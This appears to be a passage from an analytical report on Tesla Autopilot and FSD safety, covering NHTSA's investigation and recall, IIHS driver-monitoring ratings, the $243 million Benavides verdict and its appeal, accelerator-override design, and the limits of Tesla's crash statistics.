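NHTSA also had records of the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In 78%, the driver steered less than a second before impact or not at all.

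An attentive driver at 70 mph needs about 3.3 seconds to react and stop, so the 59 drivers who had five seconds or more could have avoided contact. The hazard is easier to recognize in hindsight, though. A truck ten seconds away looks half as large as one five seconds away and grows in the driver's view only a quarter as fast, so drivers need time to tell that it has stopped. That might excuse a delay of two or three seconds, but it can't explain why so many drivers never braked.

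These figures are limited because they cover only drivers who crashed. Suppose Autopilot missed a hazard in front of 1,000 drivers and 990 of them braked in time. NHTSA would see only the other ten, nearly all of whom would have braked late or not at all. The 82% could therefore occur whether drivers catch 99% of Autopilot's mistakes or only half.

NHTSA's case is stronger on design. The drivers had met Tesla's criteria for attention, and based on its tests of other makers' systems, the agency called Tesla "an industry outlier" for pairing weak monitoring with a system that invited confidence. It found that this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do. It also held that misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable, a principle Tesla's defenders can reject without disputing any number in the tables.

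### The recall of two million cars

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on December 12, 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads. Tesla wrote in the filing that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but it did not accept blame for crashes and maintained that the driver is always the operator of the vehicle.

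The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that steering has stopped | An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk; steering then cancels cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls such as stop signs |
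| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers lose attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

None of the five measures keeps Autosteer off roads with cross traffic, which the NTSB had asked for in 2017. The suspension is the strongest, because it takes the system away from people who repeatedly ignore it. By the end of 2025, Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

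### Why NHTSA doubted the remedy

NHTSA opened RQ24009 on the day it closed EA22002, to find out whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update installed, none with known injuries. Nine were frontal, six were on low-grip roads and five followed accidental overrides.

Those 20 crashes prove that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they don't show whether it helped. In the year or so to August 2023, NHTSA had placed 216 crashes in the same three groups, about 17 a month. The 20 crashes occurred in the four and a half months after the recall, a rate of between four and five a month. That rate is much lower, but the later count was preliminary, left out cars that had not yet received the update and probably missed crashes that Tesla had yet to report. Comparing the two periods properly requires mileage figures, which NHTSA requested by week for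 cars with and without the update.

NHTSA also has doubts about the remedy. The single-pull setting was Tesla's main fix for accidental overrides, which caused 111 crashes, but Tesla left it off by default in cars already on the road. Most drivers therefore had to find it in a menu and turn it on. They could turn it off again just as easily, and NHTSA's testers were able to change it while driving. Tesla may have feared confusing owners who were used to two pulls, but it could have changed the default and explained the change on the screen.

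NHTSA's laboratory also compared cars from before and after the update with the cabin camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. This is a good test of how the system handles a driver who deliberately blocks the camera, but it doesn't show how the update affects an ordinary driver whose camera has a clear view.

Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation, and had sent separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA asked why these changes were not part of the recall. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla "tried to do the least possible remedy". The opt-in setting supports his criticism. The week-long suspension is harder to dismiss as minimal, though its effect depends on how often the cars detect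 inattention.

Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its whole first response confidential, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). RQ24009 still appeared to be open in early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began, with no published finding on whether the recall worked.

### How other makers' safeguards compare

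Several other carmakers also monitored drivers poorly. IIHS rated 14 systems from nine makers in March 2024 and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Its engineers blocked the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel, then timed the car's response. The table shows seven of the systems and the three categories most relevant to a driver who has stopped watching.

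| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
| Tesla FSD (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
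| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

IIHS wants a car to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within ten seconds after a driver stops paying attention to the road. The car should add a third kind of alert or start to slow before 20 seconds, and it should be slowing by 35 seconds. Lexus Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and began to slow after 16, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Seven systems took more than 15 seconds to give two kinds of alert.

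The timing of the alert makes a large difference. Suppose a stopped truck is in view for eight seconds at 70 mph, and a distracted driver, once alerted, needs three seconds to take in the scene and 1.8 to stop. The alert must then sound no later than 3.2 seconds after the truck appears. If it sounds four seconds after the driver looks away, it will be too late only for a truck that appears in the first 0.8 seconds. If it sounds after ten seconds, just meeting the ten-second limit, it will be too late for a truck that appears in the first 6.8 seconds, or about two-thirds of the lapse.

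The IIHS ratings also suggest that Tesla is less of an outlier than NHTSA described. NHTSA had criticised Autosteer for switching off when the driver steers, which the other systems it tested did not do, but IIHS found that GM's Super Cruise also switches off. Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) reported GM's statement that Super Cruise "is meant to serve as an enhancement to the driving ...". GM did not present it as a safety feature.

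IIHS had added no post-recall Tesla software to its table by January 2026, so its ratings can't show whether the recall improved Tesla's safeguards.

### Hands off the wheel, eyes closed

Tesla has also faced pressure from customers to relax its monitoring of drivers. Around the start of 2023, a Twitter user suggested that drivers with more than 10,000 miles on FSD should no longer get alerts to keep their hands on the wheel. Musk agreed and promised an update, and NHTSA looked into it, according to *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023). Experienced users may know the system's weak spots better than new ones, but they have also had 10,000 miles to learn that it usually works without their help, so they are an odd group to exempt. Replacing hand alerts with a reliable check of the driver's eyes would be easier to defend.

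Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that many Tesla drivers now say they can take their hands off the wheel for extended periods, although Tesla has said hands must stay on it. In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, wrote to the transportation secretary about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. NBC News had collected the videos, 17 of which were from 2026. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera blocked or the driver in sunglasses or a hat.

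People can stage such videos, and 43 clips from a fleet of millions can't show how often drivers fall asleep. But closed eyes and a slumped head should be among the easiest signs for a camera to detect. If even a few of the clips are genuine, Tesla's monitoring failed for at least the length of those clips.

FSD makes supervision harder in another way, because the driver has to catch the car's own mistakes as well as hazards it misses. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2.9 million Teslas after more than 50 reports of traffic violations with FSD in use. A car that approaches a red light at 40 mph and normally brakes at 0.3 g should start braking about three seconds before the line. A driver who waits to see whether it does has two seconds left before even full braking is too late. That is enough time for someone with a foot ready, but not for a driver who needs three seconds to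 look up and understand the situation.

### What would show that supervision works

The number to measure is m, the share of the car's mistakes that drivers fail to catch, and the standard to beat is people driving themselves. If c is their rate of crashes per mile from the same kind of hazard on the same roads, supervised automation is no worse as long as

m ≤ c / f

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car fails to respond to a stopped vehicle once every 50,000 miles, and that people driving themselves hit a stopped vehicle once every five million miles. Supervising drivers would then have to catch 99% of the car's failures to match the crash rate of people driving themselves.

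A track test could reveal poor supervision quickly. Researchers could have ordinary owners drive for an hour with the assistance on, then present a soft target that the car will not brake for. If five of 20 drivers hit it, supervision is plainly inadequate. Proving that drivers avoid the target 99% of the time is much harder. It would take about 300 drivers, all of whom avoided it, and each driver could be tested only once because the target would no longer be a surprise.

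Tesla could test how alert timing affects drivers by randomly assigning different timings to owners who agree to take part, then comparing how long they look away and how late they brake. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so useful results might come within months. Random assignment would also keep Tesla's other changes to Autopilot from skewing the results, which is a problem when judging the recall by crash rates before and after it.

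Investigators of individual crashes need the record of alerts, gaze and pedal use in the final minute. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a 2024 Model Y that left Interstate 35 in Missouri and reports that Tesla said its driver assistance was engaged but redacted the filing. Releasing the alert times would help show whether the car alerted the driver, without revealing how the software works.

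## The Benavides verdict and the driver's foot on the accelerator

*Benavides v. Tesla*, the lawsuit over the 2019 Key Largo crash, made public an unusually full record of the minute before the crash. It covers when the alerts sounded, what the software detected and how far George McGee had pressed the accelerator. The two sides agreed on most of these data but disagreed about whether McGee's use of the accelerator explained why the car never braked.

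### The last minute on Card Sound Road

McGee was a few miles from home on a 100-mile drive from Boca Raton that he made two or three times a week. He used Autopilot for 84–91% of his driving time. It had already locked him out once on this trip, and one more chime would have locked him out again. Card Sound Road is a two-lane road, mostly unlit, and people often walk along it or stop at the side. Cruise control was limited to 45 mph there because the road was not a highway, so McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph.

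The times of the "will not brake" message, Autopilot's shutdown and the impact come from an order issued before the trial, in June 2025, by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The other times in the table are estimates based on an assumed steady speed of 62 mph and on the positions of the stop sign and the parked Chevrolet Tahoe in a reconstruction by Tesla's experts.

| Time before impact | Event |
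|---|---|
| About 72 seconds | McGee's accelerator overrides cruise control |
| 66 seconds | A message on the screen warns that cruise control will not brake |
| At least 11 seconds | The junction is in clear view |
| At least 3.7 seconds | The car detects the stop sign, 61 metres ahead |
| 1.65 seconds | Autopilot shuts off with a visual alert |
| 1.5 seconds | The car passes the stop sign |
| 0 | The car hits the side of the Tahoe |

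The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. McGee told officers that he hit the brakes the moment he sat up, but according to the court, he did not brake before the impact.

The car logged no cause for Autopilot's shutdown. Emergency braking often causes a late shutdown, but it never activated in this crash. The visual alert came too late to help, because a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have braked only about 4 metres from the Tahoe.

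Missy Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, studied a video from the car showing that its software had identified the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked vehicle. When the stop sign was 61 metres ahead, the Tahoe was about 103 metres away, and steady braking at 0.38 g would have stopped the car in time. A chime at that point would also have let a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time stop. A driver who needed three seconds to look up and react would still have hit the Tahoe, but would have slowed to about 46 mph.

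These figures are based on the assumption that the car would have treated approaching a stop sign at 62 mph as an emergency. Autopilot did not respond to stop signs in 2019, and McGee testified that he knew this.

### Did the pedal stop the car from braking?

Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" Before the trial, it had argued that its collision warning and emergency braking were designed for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one.

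If Tesla is right about the design, the accelerator hardly matters to the question of braking, because a car that could not brake automatically for the Tahoe would have hit it even if McGee had pressed neither pedal. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other expert, listed the likely reasons why neither system activated, which included the Tahoe's angle, the poor light, visual clutter and the car's speed, but not the accelerator.

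Moore's list weakens Tesla's claim about the override. It also weakens the plaintiffs' case, because most of the difficulties he listed would have affected any car in 2019. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed independently. She said the two systems depended heavily on each other, and the plaintiffs called the relationship between them opaque.

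Pressing the accelerator made the crash worse by adding speed. If McGee had lifted his foot, cruise control would have returned the car to 45 mph. A car at 62 mph has almost twice as much kinetic energy as one at 45, and its driver has less time to look up.

Emergency braking would probably not have prevented the crash even if it had recognised the Tahoe. To avoid contact from 62 mph, full braking has to begin about 1.6 seconds before impact. A system that brakes only when the driver can no longer swerve, about 0.9 seconds before impact, would still hit at around 40 mph. Braking that late would remove more than half of the car's kinetic energy, but nobody can say whether it would have saved Benavides, since the Tahoe, not the Tesla, struck her.

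Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington tested a 2019 Mercedes S560, a 2019 Subaru Legacy and a 2019 Volvo S60 to find out whether any would have done better. Judge Beth Bloom excluded his daytime runs, in which the cars approached the rear of a target at 25 mph, because they were too unlike the crash. She let the jury hear about the night runs towards the side of a Tahoe at about 60 mph. According to Tesla, the tests showed that none of the cars could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed.

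Harrington's night runs are good evidence about emergency braking in 2019, but they can't show whether pressing the accelerator kept the Model S from braking, because he didn't test a Model S and left driver assistance off in every car. To test that, he would have needed a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on and two sets of runs at the same Tahoe. A robot would hold the accelerator at 20% in one set and leave it alone in the other. If the car hit the Tahoe every time, the pedal was not the reason it failed to brake.

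### Should Autopilot have been available on that road?

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads like this one. This argument is stronger than their argument about braking, because it does not depend on what the car detected or where McGee's foot was. The car could evidently identify the type of road, because it limited cruise control to 45 mph there. One of Tesla's own experts admitted that the company could have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was meant for.

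General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system in this way. Tesla replied that Super Cruise needs stricter limits because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Moore pointed out that Tesla already prevented drivers from engaging Autosteer or cruise control with a door open or the seat belt unfastened, so it did not leave every decision about using them to the driver.

It is harder to show that a restriction would have prevented the crash. Moore agreed that McGee could have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign. But without Autosteer, a car travelling at 62 mph and pointed one degree off the direction of its lane drifts about half a metre every second, and that drift would probably have made McGee look up. Judge Bloom accepted similar reasoning when she allowed Moore to testify.

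### How the jury reached $243 million

The case went to trial on claims that the design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of the danger. Judge Bloom had dismissed a claim that this particular car was badly made, because nothing suggested that it differed from Tesla's design. She had also dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim, because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla told them.

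Under Florida law, a jury can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The plaintiffs do not have to identify a better car. Tesla's point that no car in 2019 would have stopped was relevant, because a jury must judge a design by the knowledge of its time, but it was not a complete defence.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owes its share of each:

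0.33 × $59 million = $19.5 million

0.33 × $70 million = $23.1 million

These total $42.6 million in compensatory damages. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish Tesla for its own conduct, so McGee's share of the fault does not reduce them.

Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only for a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Judge Bloom let the jury consider them because the NTSB had told Tesla in 2017 to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, and Tesla could have done so but did not. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court had barred a claim for punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, which arose from the Delray Beach crash, because the evidence indicated that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards. Judge Bloom answered that the plaintiffs in her case had more evidence of what Tesla knew and could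 have fixed.

Much of the appeal is about the $200 million in punitive damages. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. The award would stand if a court used the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which gives a limit of $387 million, but it would exceed the limit of about $128 million based on Tesla's share alone. Tesla argues that the limit should be based on its share, and that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to no more than that share.

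| Possible outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
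| No punitive damages, and compensatory damages cut as Tesla asks | $23 million | None | $23 million |

Tesla would owe nothing if the appeals court finds it not liable at all. The company turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*.

### What the verdict settles about emergency braking

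The verdict does not show that Tesla's emergency braking was defective, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Only one of the three design defects that the plaintiffs alleged concerned braking: the lack of braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The jury could hold Tesla liable for one of the other defects, or for inadequate warnings, without accepting the braking claim. In its motion, Tesla asked for a new trial if even one of the theories lacked sufficient evidence, which suggests that it could not tell which ones the jury had accepted.

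Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* treats road restriction and driver attention as the main theories and suggests that the jury agreed with both. This is the most plausible reading because Moore never firmly claimed that emergency braking should have activated.

The verdict also does not establish whether McGee turned off the braking by pressing the accelerator. A juror could believe Tesla on that point and still hold it partly responsible for letting him use Autopilot on Card Sound Road. The jury did reject Tesla's claim that McGee alone caused the crash. So, at least in this case, a driver's override does not automatically clear the carmaker, unless the appeals court disagrees.

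### The appeal

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public on February 20, 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia.

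On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to cut punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. They argue that excessive punishment discourages useful innovation and that Judge Bloom failed to apply the state's cap, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

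凤凰网, a Chinese news site, also describes a dispute over a $25,000 donation to a fundraising committee of Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier. The money came about three weeks before the filing, from a political committee linked to the Southern Group, which lobbies for Tesla. The reporter who first noted the timing cautioned that the firm has many clients and that the money could not be tied to Tesla. The argument about the cap depends on the wording of a Florida statute, so the court can judge it without deciding why the states got involved.

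Business groups filed briefs the same day. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the jury had no legal basis for punishing Tesla because it found the driver mainly responsible. But a company can behave recklessly and still bear the smaller share of the blame for a crash. The objection from *Banner*, that Tesla's design met the standards of its time, is stronger.

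The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and its latest update is the July 9 briefs.

### Why Tesla won in California in 2023

In 2023, Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot crashes, according to a Reuters account carried by Carrier Management, an insurance news site. In the Los Angeles case, a Model S had swerved into a curb and injured its driver. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had warned drivers about the system and that distraction was to blame.

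The trial in Riverside County concerned a 2019 crash in which a Model 3 left a highway at 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. The driver, Micah Lee, died, and his two passengers were seriously injured. Tesla said that Lee had drunk alcohol before driving and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The plaintiffs relied partly on an internal Tesla analysis from 2017 that mentioned an "incorrect steering command". Tesla said the document dealt with theoretical problems. The jury voted 9–3 for Tesla.

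Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, took the two results as a sign that juries still held the person in the driver's seat responsible. The Florida jury also put most of the blame on the driver, assigning McGee two-thirds of it. The three verdicts therefore don't show a reversal in how jurors view drivers.

The Riverside jury considered only whether a manufacturing defect affected the steering. In the Florida case, Judge Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim, and Tesla lost on claims about its design and warnings. Nobody disputed that Autopilot was steering as the car approached the junction in Key Largo.

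It also mattered that Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong. Marquette University Law School notes that in most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla. The same split of blame can therefore cost Tesla $243 million or nothing, depending on who was hurt. The California cases provide little evidence about emergency braking because neither was about a car that failed to brake for an obstacle.

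### A fully pressed accelerator in Texas

In June 2026 a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police he had been using Autopilot when he lost control, according to *A Tesla on Autopilot plowed into a Texas home* (Popa, 2026). NHTSA began a special crash investigation. The NTSB later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, Law360 reported.

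Tesla's claim that the driver overrode the car is much stronger for Katy than for Key Largo, because a driver who floors the pedal is demanding all the power the car has. In Key Largo, McGee never pressed his pedal by more than 20%, and he held it for over a minute while Autosteer kept the car in its lane. He was asking for a higher speed, and he had begun to do so long before the Tahoe came into view.

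The NTSB's finding explains why Autopilot would not have been slowing the car, but it does not by itself explain why the driver floored the accelerator. He may have meant to accelerate, or he may have pressed the wrong pedal while trying to brake. A record of pedal position would look the same in both cases. If he thought he was braking, "the driver overrode the system" poorly describes what happened.

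### When should the accelerator cancel braking?

Drivers need to be able to override the car, for instance when it brakes for no reason with a truck close behind. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that ordinary buyers who were steering and accelerating would not have expected a 2019 car to take back control. But drivers also press the accelerator by mistake or without having seen the obstacle, and in those cases letting the accelerator override automatic braking is the wrong choice.

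The car has to judge which is more likely. Let s be the chance that the driver has not seen the obstacle or has pressed the wrong pedal. Let B be the harm that braking would then prevent, and H the harm from braking against a driver who has good reason to go. Braking is the better choice when

s > H / (H + B)

If, to use an invented figure, braking for an obstacle the driver hasn't seen prevents ten times as much harm as wrongly blocking the driver causes, the car should brake when there is more than a 9% chance that the driver is unaware or mistaken. Braking prevents more harm at high speed and when people are in the way, and wrongly blocking the driver causes more harm when another vehicle is close behind.

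Pressure on the accelerator that began before an obstacle appeared can't be a response to it, so light, steady pressure should not cancel emergency braking. Tesla's manual seems to follow this principle by requiring hard acceleration, though it is unclear about a pedal that is already held down. A driver who presses harder after a warning has probably noticed something and decided to keep going, which is a much better reason to cancel the braking.

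Cruise control is a harder case, because a light press on the accelerator stops it from braking. Tesla can fairly say that someone who controls the speed by foot is driving as people do in an ordinary car, although an ordinary car does not keep steering itself. At Key Largo, McGee controlled the speed while the car steered, and nobody was watching for obstacles. He had a hand on the wheel, which satisfied Tesla's check for attention.

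Tesla could close that gap while still letting drivers use the accelerator. A short press could override cruise control, as it does now, but if the press lasted more than ten seconds, the car could sound a chime and then hand back the steering if the driver did not respond. This would annoy drivers who like to go faster than the limit on Autosteer, but they could avoid it by steering for themselves.

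Collision warnings should keep working however far the driver presses the accelerator. A warning takes no control from the driver, so a false one is mainly an irritation. Even if Tesla is right that pressing the accelerator should have prevented braking at Key Largo, that would not justify the car's failure to warn the driver.

Pedal errors are the most difficult problem because a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may press harder when the car fails to slow. The software would then detect a hard press after a warning, as it would if the driver had decided to keep going. Tesla's 2019 manual described a feature for a related situation, Obstacle-Aware Acceleration, which reduces acceleration when the car detects an object directly ahead. The manual warned that the feature might only lessen the impact of a collision.

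Cutting the power is a sensible compromise at low speed, because a mistake by the system leaves the driver with a slow car rather than a sudden stop. If a driver floors the accelerator at 10 mph, 20 metres from a house, and the car accelerates at 0.5 g, it hits the house at about 33 mph. If the car cuts the power instead, it hits at no more than 10 mph even without braking, with less than a tenth of the energy.

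The car could restore full power once the driver lifts off the accelerator and presses it again, which would delay someone who needs to move by perhaps a second. Researchers could test in a simulator whether panicking drivers would also lift off and press again. If many did, the car would need to wait longer or check its speed and surroundings before restoring power. At highway speed, where a sudden loss of power could be dangerous and deliberate hard acceleration is more common, the car should usually obey the accelerator.

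## What crash figures can and cannot show

When a Tesla fails a test, the company usually answers that its cars crash far less often with assistance on than off. Crashes per mile on real roads are a better measure of safety than any single test. But drivers choose when to switch assistance on, so the miles driven with it on differ from other miles in ways unrelated to the software.

### Tesla's latest figures

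Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* gives Tesla's Autopilot figures for the third quarter of 2025, and Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025) gives the US average that Tesla compared them with. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the FSD figures, which cover the United States and Canada.

| Driving | Autopilot report, late 2025 | FSD report, early 2026 |
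|---|---|---|
| Assistance on | 6.36 million miles per crash | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | – | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, without them | – | 855,000 |
| Tesla without Autopilot, all cars | 993,000 | – |
| US average | 702,000 | 660,000 |

FSD goes eight times as far between crashes as the average American car, but only 2.4 times as far as a human-driven Tesla with active safety features, which include emergency braking. Tesla advertises the larger figure. *特斯拉发布影响力报告* (于 and 云, 2026) reported that Tesla's annual report for 2025 put major collisions with assistance on at one-eighth of the US average. By November 2026 the claim had grown to nine times fewer collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla.

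Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, defines a major collision as one that fires an airbag or another single-use restraint. A minor collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without firing a restraint. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

NHTSA's crash reports use a 30-second window. Tesla's shorter window leaves out a crash in which the driver takes control of a car already in trouble seven seconds before impact. The longer one includes a crash in which the driver switches FSD off, drives normally for half a minute and then hits something. Neither count shows what caused a crash, and Tesla could easily publish both.

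Tesla's figures may also miss some of the worst crashes, because they rely on automatic reports from the cars. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data because the car was too badly damaged. NHTSA had already raised the possibility of under-reporting in its visibility inquiry.

### How assistance can look safer without helping

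The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose steering assistance has no effect on safety. Older cars without emergency braking crash 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and 2.0 times on other roads. Newer cars crash 20% less often, and emergency braking prevents 25% of the remaining crashes, which leaves 0.3 per million miles on motorways and 1.2 on other roads.

If h is the share of miles on motorways, the overall crash rate is

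h × (motorway rate) + (1 − h) × (rate on other roads)

Drivers use the assistance only in newer cars with emergency braking, and 90% of the miles they drive with it are on motorways. At 0.3 crashes per million miles on motorways and 1.2 on other roads, the overall rate with assistance is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1.2, or 0.39 crashes per million miles.

| Comparison group | Crashes per million miles | How assistance appears |
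|---|---|---|
| Same cars driven by hand, 90% motorway | 0.39 | No safer |
| Same cars driven by hand, 25% motorway | 0.98 | 2.5 times safer |
| As above, without emergency braking | 1.30 | 3.3 times safer |
| As above, but older cars | 1.63 | 4.2 times safer |

The assistance appears to cut crashes by three-quarters although it has no effect on them. If the company also counted its own cars' crashes only when an airbag deployed, but counted other cars' crashes whenever a tow truck was needed, the apparent advantage could grow to tenfold or more.

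### Corrections for the crash, the car and the driver

Tesla wrongly compared its own airbag crashes with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle was towed, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2026). Tesla had claimed that cars on Autopilot or FSD went ten times as far between crashes. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison using airbag crashes on both sides and got about three times. Tesla's count also includes crashes that set off other single-use restraints, such as explosive seat-belt tensioners, so a fully matched comparison might give a slightly higher figure.

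Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer, because other differences remain. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment. Tesla's estimate that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year assumes that FSD Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

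Road type matters at least as much as the car's age. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) estimated how much Autopilot driving took place on freeways, using a study of how owners drove the same models. Tesla's early reports implied that cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often than Teslas with only active safety features. After Goodall allowed for road type, the difference was 10%. He also calculated that adjusting for the age of Tesla's owners would raise its reported crash rates by 11%, which matters for any comparison with the general public.

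In January 2023 Tesla revised its past figures, saying they had included duplicate records and crashes in which no restraint had deployed. It also merged its two groups for driving without Autopilot, one with active safety features and one without. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, found that the merged group had nearly the same crash rate as the old group without those features. This is odd because the emergency braking system turns on every time a Tesla starts, and 93% of owners in an earlier study of several makes had left theirs on. Goodall found no explanation that fit all the data.

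The change made Autopilot look better. On average over the eleven quarters from mid-2018 to early 2021, Autopilot's crash rate had been 1.8 times lower than that of Teslas with active safety features. After the revision, readers could compare Autopilot only with the merged group, whose rate was 2.6 times higher.

Tesla has since met some of these objections. In November 2025 it began reporting crash figures for FSD that exclude Autopilot, separated highways from other roads, and showed manually driven Teslas with active safety features as their own group. Koopman pointed out that, on highways, FSD looks 1.8 times safer than this group and 5.9 times safer than the US average.

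For Europe, Tesla divided its North American collisions from January to October 2025 among four road types. The table gives major collisions per million miles.

| Road | FSD | Driven by hand, with active safety | FSD's share of its miles | Manual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 63% | 46% |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 22% | 33% |
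| Local | 0.597 | 0.999 | 4% | 11% |

FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, a rate 2.5 times lower than that of manually driven Teslas. At the manual rate for each type of road, people driving those miles would have had about 750, so correcting for road type reduces FSD's advantage from a factor of 2.5 to about 2. This is the best public evidence in Tesla's favour, and much stronger than the old Autopilot figures.

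Tesla's figures do not prove that FSD halves crashes. Tesla says it cannot separate the miles by weather, traffic, time of day or difficulty, and describes the results as associations rather than causal estimates. The FSD figures cover only cars with the newer Hardware 4 computer, but Tesla does not say that the manual-driving figures are limited to those cars. Drivers also tend to switch assistance off when a situation looks difficult, and Koopman notes reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare. If a crash follows in those conditions, it counts as manual driving once the system has been off for five seconds.

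Tesla also reports 74–84% fewer emergency braking activations with FSD on. That is weak evidence of safety, because FSD normally brakes before emergency braking is needed. If the cameras miss an obstacle, both systems may fail to respond, and that failure won't appear in the activation count.

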